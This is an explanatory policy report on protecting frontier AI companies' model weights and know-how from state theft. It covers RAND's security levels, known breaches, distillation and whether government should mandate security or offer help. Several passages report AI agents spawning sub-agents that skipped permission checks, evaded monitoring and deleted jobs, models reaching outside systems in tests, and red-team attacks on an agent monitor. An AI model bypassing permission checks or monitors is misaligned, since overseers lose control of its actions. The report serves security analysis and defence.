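# Requiring cybersecurity at frontier AI companies and offering them government security experts

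## What has to be protected, from whom, and what counts as a mandate or as help

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal their work, and a government that wants to prevent the theft has broadly two tools. It can require the companies by law to meet security standards. It can also offer them its own security specialists, who know how spies break into computer networks, but the companies can refuse this help. Policymakers, chiefly in the United States, are still debating whether to use one of these tools or both.

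### Weights, and what else is worth stealing

The main target is a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. A developer trains a model by running a vast quantity of text and other data through it while a procedure repeatedly adjusts these numbers. The final weights contain most of what the developer paid for, and they are stored in a file. The file is large (terabytes for a frontier model in 2024), but anyone who copies it can run the model without its developer.

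The standard work on guarding that file is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, published by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It gives two reasons for starting with the weights. First, a model costs far more to train than to run, and a thief who has the weights can run it without paying to train it. Estimates from the time put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Second, weights are easier to guard than most other information about a model. Few people need to read out the full set of numbers, whereas many engineers need to know a model's architecture, its basic design, and any of them could disclose it from memory.

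A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. It normally runs the model on servers it manages, so it can log what users ask, suspend an account, add a safeguard or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines, and the thief can copy the file again. RAND points to at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Those leaks are evidence that the loss is permanent, but nobody has shown that an intelligence service was behind either. The argument doesn't apply to models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, and Nevo and colleagues leave those out.

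Besides its model weights, a frontier AI company has valuable unreleased source code, training methods and research findings, which a rival could use to build a comparable model with less trial and error. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), finds this know-how much harder to protect than weights because it is scattered across code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The report lists 44 routes of attack and recommends, above all, dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. At the upper levels of protection, this means isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel. A law that covered only weights would therefore leave much of what is valuable unprotected, but extending it to know-how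 would greatly affect how researchers live and work.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training a new model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it requires little more than access as a customer, so securing the weights does not prevent it. Nevo and colleagues include it among their routes of attack, although in 2024 their experts rated its chances of success low for most attackers and warned that the rating could change quickly.

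Security at frontier AI companies also depends on their suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models largely in data centres that belong to cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, on chips that Nvidia and a few others design. Google develops models, provides cloud services and designs chips. An attacker who gets into a supplier's software, equipment or staff may reach the weights without touching the developer's own network. Nevo and colleagues estimate that attacks through the services and equipment a company uses are likely to succeed when criminal syndicates carry them out, and very likely to succeed when states do. A security duty or an offer of help that covers only the developer misses those routes.

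### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection a company needs depends on who is attacking it. Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the people, time, money and prior access available for a single operation. They match each class with a security level (SL) that should stop attacks of that class.

| Attacker class | Size of the operation | Who typically mounts it | Matching level |
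|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, with personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone, hacker groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, with major infrastructure; or an insider with few resources but real access | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
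| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | The most capable states, for a handful of targets | SL5 |

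The classes describe operations, not organisations. A leading state can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but it keeps OC5 operations for its few most important targets. So a company choosing between SL4 and SL5 has to guess how badly a state attacker (an intelligence service or military unit, or a group working for one) wants its model. Insiders are people with authorised access who steal, leak or sabotage, by choice or under pressure. They share a class with crime syndicates only because defending against either costs about the same. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their class of attacker, but the wording for SL5 is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of the highest class.

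The levels rest on expert judgement, which RAND gathered by interviewing 32 people (31 in the report's conclusion): six government information-security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers compiled a list of routes to the weights from these interviews and the published literature. They included a route if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that remain secret. The list has 38 routes in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. Only a small number of advanced techniques were included on the basis of secret cases, but readers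 have to take those on trust.

The experts then estimated, for each route and each class of attacker, the chance that a single operation would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (over 80 per cent). They assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, and that success meant getting closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. Bribing or recruiting an employee scores 1 for a lone professional hacker but 4 for an OC3 operation. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for attackers up to OC3, then 3 and 5 for the two state classes. The scores are rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes and each score marks the middle of a discussion, not a calculated average.

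The scores largely determined the level of each protective measure. A measure against an attack route belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1 until OC4, so protection against them starts at SL4. Further rounds of consultation adjusted the result. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the report's overview lists contain about 160 measures in all. Nevo and colleagues single out eight recommendations as urgent, most of them achievable within about a year.

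One of the report's main findings is that some attack routes are open only to states. The number of these routes is eight in the body of the report, "about a dozen" in the summary, and nine in the published scores. The discrepancy hardly matters for the argument, since by any of these counts a company that has prepared only for criminals is still exposed to several routes. There is also reason to think that the scores understate what states can do. An intelligence service reuses tools it has already paid for, so one more theft costs it little, whereas outsiders tend to price an attack by what its tools would cost to buy.

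The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about the details of SL3. Their disagreement about the two highest levels was fundamental. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. These two levels matter most for a policy aimed at state attackers, so a legislator who wants to write "SL4" into a statute should know how much the experts disagreed about it. RAND also says that its lists are not meant to be used as a standard or a compliance regime, and it does not say which models should have which level.

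The RAND report says that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that getting there will probably take help from the national security community. If that still holds, a law that required SL5 without providing such help would require something companies cannot buy. Government involvement does not guarantee security either. RAND cites the American intelligence community's 2023 public threat assessment, according to which several foreign services can penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States, and infers that the requirements and resources those sectors get do not reliably keep foreign states out. Disrupting a pipeline is different from stealing a file, so the inference applies only loosely to AI companies, but it is a reason not to be too confident in either rules or help.

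### The American agencies and their new names

The American bodies that can require security measures or offer help are spread over several departments, and two of the relevant offices have recently changed their names. On 29 September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The change is one of vocabulary, since the order defines the new term as whatever existing law defines as artificial intelligence (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*).

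- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and provides cybersecurity products and services; in October 2026 the NSA (2026) was calling its AI security office the Super Intelligence Security Center.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises and assists civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure.
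- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage, computer intrusions and the theft of trade secrets inside the United States.
- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vets people for security clearances and oversees contractors that hold classified information.
- The Commerce Department's AI standards centre, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates frontier models and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

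The Commerce centre has had three names. It began as the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, as MeriTalk recounts in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). It has since been renamed again, but most writing on the subject still calls it CAISI.

### Mandate, assistance and condition

A mandate is a security duty that law or regulation imposes, with a penalty for failing to meet it. Assistance is government expertise, intelligence, testing or services that a company may decline without penalty. A condition falls between the two. It is a security duty that a company accepts in return for something it wants, such as a government contract. You can usually classify a measure by where the duty comes from and what happens to a company that refuses, though some measures are hard to classify even then.

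Official guidance that nobody enforces counts as assistance. On 20 October 2026, the NSA, the Commerce centre, CISA and others published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents under test act outside their users' intentions, for instance by moving sensitive data to systems where it should not be. The agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but a company that ignores them breaks no rule. Guidance can later gain legal force without any change to its text if a regulator refers to it in a binding rule, or if a court treats it after a breach as the measure of reasonable care. It can also gain force through contracts. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a catalogue of security requirements that RAND includes in SL3, binds no private company by itself, but the Defense Department makes it binding by writing it into contracts.

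Such a contract clause is the second awkward case. A supplier that breaches it can lose the contract or end up in court, so to the company it may feel exactly like regulation. It is still a condition, because the company could have refused to sign. Some companies are freer to refuse than others. A shipbuilder whose only customer is the Pentagon can hardly walk away, whereas an AI company with millions of paying users can. The clause also usually covers the government's information and not the company's most valuable secret, so a developer could comply in full on the systems it uses for defence work while keeping the weights of its commercial models elsewhere under weaker protection. A licence that every developer needed before it could train or sell a model would be a mandate, even if its drafters called it a condition, because no developer could lawfully do business without it.

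An offer of help is hardest to distinguish from a mandate when it comes from an agency that also has power over the company. *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce centre agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The centre is not a regulator, but it belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides which exports of advanced chips may go ahead, including chips for American companies' data centres abroad. A company that refused the testing would face no formal penalty, but its lawyers might still advise against refusing. The Paraguayan newspaper also describes the agreements as a turn away from the administration's hands-off approach, which gives a cautious company another reason to sign.

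This meets the definition of assistance. Whether it is assistance in practice depends on facts that outsiders can rarely see, such as whether the department keeps its testers separate from its licensing officials, whether the testers' findings can be used in an enforcement case, and whether any company has refused without penalty. If a statute or written agreement settles those points, it is fairly safe to call the offer assistance. Otherwise, a company has grounds to treat it as a mandate with an unstated penalty.

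## How well the companies are protected now

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not states. The report is the closest thing to an outside assessment of the two companies' security. Its reliability depends on who conducted the reviews and what they could see.

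### The December 2026 ratings

The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its requests for comment. Other newsrooms relayed only a position on the scale and did not list the measures that either company lacks. "Just below" SL3 could therefore describe a company missing two measures or one missing twenty.

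One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. She is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is a little harsher than what the two unnamed sources said. Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to newmoney's *Financial Times* summary. She wants the government more involved in the companies' security, so she has a side in the policy debate, though that doesn't make her wrong.

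Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, reports this objection. The Reuters and *Hindustan Times* accounts don't include it, so it needs some caution too.

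If the objection is accurate, it makes the ratings less certain but does not refute them. Reviewers outside a company can read its published policies, interview current and former staff, and probe its internet-facing machines. They cannot count the people whose credentials give access to the model weights, or check that an alarm goes off when someone copies a large file, and much of RAND's list consists of measures like these. A rating could be too low because the company has controls it keeps quiet about, or too high because it has weaknesses it has not noticed.

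The ratings drew extra attention because of an NSA warning two days earlier. Daily Sabah reports that the agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though its joint statement with other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Gupta goes further, writing that the two companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards. By either account, a thief inside one of these companies might now find research results worth stealing, as well as the model that helped produce them.

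### What the companies say about their own defences

The best support for the ratings comes from Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose, with an appendix on the security of the weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading on a security blog, the protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) and corporate spies. Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use new combinations of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about).

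Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently stops such attackers. Its admission about itself deserves a good deal of weight because it goes against the company's own interest, but its claim about rivals deserves less, since Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and has an obvious reason to prefer that none of them is ahead.

The protections belong to a tier that Anthropic calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 come from different scales, though they address roughly the same attackers. When Anthropic introduced the tier in 2025, it described more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Its policy that year also put some state-sponsored programmes in scope, provided that they used broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic does not claim to stop a state that targets it specifically and uses new tools.

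Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced. That day, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a revision it called minor. RAND's SL3 is supposed to hold against an insider who has few resources but real access. Anthropic must still guard against basic insider risk, but it isn't obvious that this covers every such insider. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard and still miss part of SL3, which would fit Rosen's description.

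The August report names ten controls. One limits how fast data can leave the network. If the limit were 100 megabits a second, for example, a terabyte would take about 22 hours to copy out, which gives defenders time to notice. Two people must approve any access to the weights, so one dishonest employee cannot get them alone. Computers run only programs on an approved list. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon becomes useless. Each of these controls makes an attack harder, but each relies on software to enforce it, and an attacker who knows of an undiscovered flaw in that software may be able to disable the control. Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls, and according to ai.rud.is, readers cannot tell which six.

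According to the same blog, Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers who use them are improving too. And as Anthropic closes off other ways to copy its models, for instance by checking customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

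Anthropic's security falls short of what it recommends for the industry. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's recommendations for all developers name RAND's SL4 and include protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic separates these recommendations from its unilateral commitments, so falling short of them does not break a promise.

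Meanwhile, the model weights that a thief could steal have become more valuable. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public but restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its hacking abilities. According to ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights. Fable 5 differs only in the broader set of filters that Anthropic runs around it. These filters are not part of the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also keeps a model for internal use, Model 2. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but still guards its weights with ASL-3 protections.

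OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie security to what a model can do. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels broadly aligned with RAND's, up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for models that reach a stated level of ability, and they are poor evidence of how well a company guards its weights today. The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind is better or worse protected.

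Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close the gap. In August 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It announced the move after incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, so some of those engineers are presumably working on containing the models rather than protecting against spies.

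Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its findings. Reviewers with such access could settle a dispute like the one over RAND's ratings. But the arrangement is for assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices, and METR may not test whether a foreign intelligence service could reach the weights.

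### What known breaches and lapses reveal

Security incidents are better evidence of weakness than ratings and policies, which describe how defences should perform. But they are a skewed sample, since they include only the failures that somebody noticed and made public.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer data. The *New York Times* reported the intrusion in July 2024. The case illustrates how know-how can leak through ordinary office software, and it shows that a frontier AI company can keep a breach quiet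 for more than a year.

The evidence about insiders is firmer, because a court has tested it. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, for about a year he copied material from Google's internal files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The documents concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not the weights of a model. The verdict shows that an employee with legitimate access and no special tools could get valuable secrets out of one of the world's most experienced technology companies. It does not establish that Ding worked for an intelligence service, because economic espionage in American law means stealing a secret with the intention or knowledge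 that a foreign government will benefit. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, written after the indictment and before the verdict, objects that such prosecutions catch spies only once they are already inside.

Suppliers are another weak point. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic closed the hole the day it learned of it and says that nobody gained access to weights or customer data. Using a model through a key is much less serious than having a copy of it, but these contractors reached a restricted model without the resources of a foreign intelligence service.

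The strangest lapse in the August report involves AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's use of AI. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were not covered by automated monitoring. People found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, which a spy in control of the agents would have taken care not to do. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, though its offline monitoring still does not cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters.

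Over three weeks in February and March 2026, a METR employee with inside access attacked the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has patched. This is only partial evidence of how well the company is protected against foreign spies, because the system is designed to catch misbehaving models. But one would expect to find new vulnerabilities in defences that nobody independent had attacked before.

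Broader claims about the industry are harder to assess. Arnold summarises, with some alarm, an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an American consultancy. Gladstone described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, Chinese-made components that could let attackers in and that companies cannot easily replace, and a method for reconstructing a small model's architecture from the power consumption of its hardware. By Arnold's account, Gladstone concluded that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to critical secrets, including model weights.

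Arnold says the researchers had extraordinary inside access, which he thinks probably came from their relationship with the government. That access would make their report better informed than most, but it also means that readers have to take much of it on trust. The findings also differ in how relevant they are to theft of model weights. Shutting down a data centre is sabotage and doesn't give the attacker a copy of anything. Working out the architecture of a small model is very different from extracting the weights of a large one. Only the claim about existing Chinese access bears directly on theft of the weights, and it is a judgement of probability.

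In July 2026, former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning, that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony is some evidence even without examples, because they may know of cases they cannot describe in public, but outsiders cannot check it. If they are right, the government that would set the standards or send the specialists is itself behind.

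### Distillation, which needs no break-in

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA published a joint advisory about distillation that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the agencies accuse them of extracting abilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted".

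According to the advisory, American developers block customers in certain countries, so the companies first buy access through resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations", and take out premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers. They spread their requests over the American developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single provider sees the whole pattern. They then collect a very large number of answers. They also try to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which it produces before it answers, because a new model learns more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. Finally, they train their own model on what they have collected.

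None of this requires access to the weights, so guarding them more closely would not help. Each request may look like ordinary use, so a developer can identify the customer only from the pattern across requests. The agencies therefore advise developers to watch for unusual accounts and for subscriptions with implausibly heavy use, to share intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make them less useful as training material. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it.

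Anthropic attributes one campaign of 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to people connected with Alibaba, according to Qubit's Hungarian news article *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so its attribution would be weak evidence by itself. The advisory gives it some support because three agencies with their own sources also name Alibaba, although they may have relied partly on the developers' logs.

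Countermeasures help somewhat. Anthropic replaces its models' hidden reasoning with a summary, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text its agents write between steps. Its researchers tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts. The copies gained clearly less ability in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

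Distillation is a limited substitute for stealing a model's weights. It copies only abilities that show up in the model's answers, usually imperfectly, and it does not work on a model that has no outside users, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Defenses against distillation and defenses against theft therefore prevent different losses. If Anthropic is right about attackers' incentives, each success in blocking distillation also gives a determined rival more reason to steal the weights.

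### Whether a state has already stolen a frontier model

No government or company is publicly known to have confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. As newmoney points out, the December ratings measure how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether one has succeeded. Gladstone AI's claim that China probably has access is the closest thing to an allegation, but it is far from a confirmed case.

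The lack of a confirmed case proves little, though. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the developer's service runs as before. Detection depends on logs, which can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges from its feedback contractors without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught, so the error went unnoticed for eleven months. The filters were a safeguard against misuse, not against theft of the weights, but a similar fault in a system for detecting theft would hide the theft as well.

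Those who find out about a breach may have reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI did after the 2023 intrusion. An intelligence agency that learns of a theft by spying on the thief would reveal its source if it announced the theft. A state that has stolen a model can also use it in secret, without publishing or selling it.

The scale of distillation is weak evidence that Claude's weights have not been stolen. If Alibaba's engineers had them, they would hardly need 151 million exchanges to imitate the model. But an intelligence service that had stolen a model might well not share it with a commercial company, so this is better evidence about what Alibaba has than about what the Chinese state has.

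## What stronger security takes and what it costs

If OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3, they are one or two levels short of protecting their weights from foreign intelligence services. Up to SL3, a company can rely largely on well-designed software. From SL4, Nevo and colleagues want specialised hardware to enforce the rules at the most critical points, because they no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware there. The table lists the main requirements each level adds.

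| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | No one or two people can physically reach the weights without further approval | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Programs | Small, reviewed interfaces to the weights | Single-purpose hardware at every outside connection | Outside connections only where a live service needs them |
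| Weights in use | No special protection | Confidential computing | Weights stay on an isolated network or in a sealed device |
| Outgoing data | Limits on some interfaces, for example 1% of the weights a year | Hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% a year | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
| Staff | Background checks for all, screening every six months for those with sensitive access | Vetting like that of people who handle nuclear weapons | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for key people |
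| Site | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path | Guards on all routes, no phones nearby | Armed guards, frequent inspection of every device |
| Hardware suppliers | Reputable and independent | Audits of the code inside all hardware | In-house, or on a list from a highly trusted source |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes that it would hold even after every other layer had failed.

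### What each measure blocks and leaves open

Cutting the number of people who can reach the weights gives a spy fewer employees to bribe and a hacker fewer accounts to steal. The people who keep access can still be bribed or hacked, and an attacker who learns their names knows whom to target. The experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how far to cut. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

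Limiting the programs is difficult. Most researchers need only the results of running a model, so a company can give them an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs without revealing the weights. But an interface that looks harmless may leak the weights if someone uses it often enough. For instance, if a program looks up a single weight on request, an employee can run it repeatedly until they have copied all the weights. Reviewers therefore have to work out how much an interface could reveal over months of use. Even an interface that never leaks weights still returns outputs, which someone could use for distillation.

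Two-person approval, which Anthropic already requires for access to its weights, can also protect sensitive code from a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen account. It fails if two people collude, or if a hacker who controls two employees' laptops proposes a malicious change from one and approves it from the other overnight. At SL4, changes to the code that gives access to the weights must therefore wait, for instance for 24 hours, which gives other engineers time to object but only helps if someone reviews the changes.

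Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or crossing a network, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. A hacker who controls the host computer may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed area of the chip, where only approved code can run. The RAND experts agreed overwhelmingly that companies should adopt it, although it was not ready for routine use on AI chips in 2024.

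The chips on sale still have gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor for part of this protection. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical tampering from the attacks they promise to resist. An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining operations that are each permitted.

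An isolated network has no outside connection, so a hacker abroad cannot log in. Somebody or something has to carry the attack inside. Training data could carry it, because companies collect much of that data from outside and an attacker may have planted text that corrupts the model. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold and screen all outside data in a separate staging area, but they concede that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers.

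Isolation also makes it hard to sell access to a model, since customers need a connection. Nevo and colleagues suggest providing access through a sealed, tamper-proof device that holds the weights and can only run the model and accept limited further training. They knew of no such device in 2024. The Task Force avoids the problem by designing its network for internal use by a developer close to automating AI research, which would earn more by using its best model for research than by serving customers.

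Vetting is meant to catch agents a foreign service has trained and sent to apply for a job, and employees it could easily bribe or threaten. It works less well against someone a spy approaches after the check, so companies have to keep watching. Co-workers sometimes notice warning signs. Nevo and colleagues cite a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. People had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of those cases, but the report did not establish that anyone had in the rest.

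A private employer also cannot check everything that a government investigator can. The Task Force's vetting scheme is modeled on the questionnaire for government security clearances but relies on sources that a private company may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting inherently limited and leave open whether SL5 is possible without government involvement. They also ask whether companies could monitor staff closely enough under the strict privacy laws of California and Illinois.

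Guards, locked entrances and phone bans make it hard for an intruder to steal a machine or plant a device. Metal shielding counters side-channel attacks that read a machine's electromagnetic emissions. For the racks that hold the weights, Thiergart and colleagues require shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power. None of these measures hinders an employee who is allowed in the room, so SL5 forbids anyone to work there alone.

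A company needs trusted suppliers because a backdoor built into a chip at the factory could bypass every other security measure. The company can inspect samples and buy from several makers, but few firms design advanced AI chips, so it has little choice of supplier. Chip designers also have to include security features before manufacturing begins, so a company that wants them must ask for them years ahead. For software, SL4 includes SLSA, an industry specification that covers how suppliers build their programs. A program can meet SLSA while relying on other programs that don't, and SLSA does not rule out a supplier deliberately writing malicious code.

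### How long it takes to copy the weights

A company that limits outgoing data assumes that an attacker may get in, and tries to make the theft too slow to be worthwhile. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes), a thief needs about 5.6 hours to copy them at 100 megabytes a second. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 23 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes more than six years, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

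However, a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and Nevo and colleagues warn that a copy with only 4 bits per weight still performs decently. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, called experts, so a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities. An attacker who can run programs next to the weights could shrink the copy in these ways before sending anything out.

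| Speed | All 2 terabytes | 4-bit copy (500 gigabytes) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days | 35 hours |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 145 days |

At the slowest speed, compression cuts the time needed to copy the weights from six years to less than five months. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Their example limit for SL4 is 5 per cent of the weights a year, which for this model averages about 3 kilobytes a second. At that rate, even the smallest copy in the table would take 15 months to transfer.

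Oddly, the SL5 limit is looser for a model of this size. Fifty gigabytes a month adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, more than a full 4-bit copy. But the limit covers drives and documents as well as network traffic, and several people must review and approve each transfer, so the protection depends more on the reviewers than on the limit.

Attackers can also get around the limit without compressing the weights. A thief who carries a drive out of the building bypasses the network. An insider who manages the limit can raise it or add a second connection that isn't counted toward it. To prevent this, SL4 builds the limit into the hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry more data, though someone with access to the room could still swap the cable. If a company keeps copies at several sites, an attacker inside all of them could take a different part of the file from each. The method also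 requires the weights to be much larger than anything the company legitimately needs to send out, so it would protect a small model poorly.

### Tested security and documented security

A company can have every control in the first table on paper and still be easy to steal from. Only a break-in attempt by skilled people gives much evidence that the controls work.

Suppose, for example, that a company requires two engineers to approve any change to the code that handles the weights. An auditor with a checklist would pass this control after reading the policy, seeing that the setting is on, and finding two names on each change in a sample. A tester with an ordinary engineer's login would look for a way around it. The tester might find that an emergency option lets one engineer force a change through, or that an engineer can edit the files directly, outside the tool that requires approval. Either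 bypass would mean that the control fails the test despite passing the audit. Nevo and colleagues say companies must close both.

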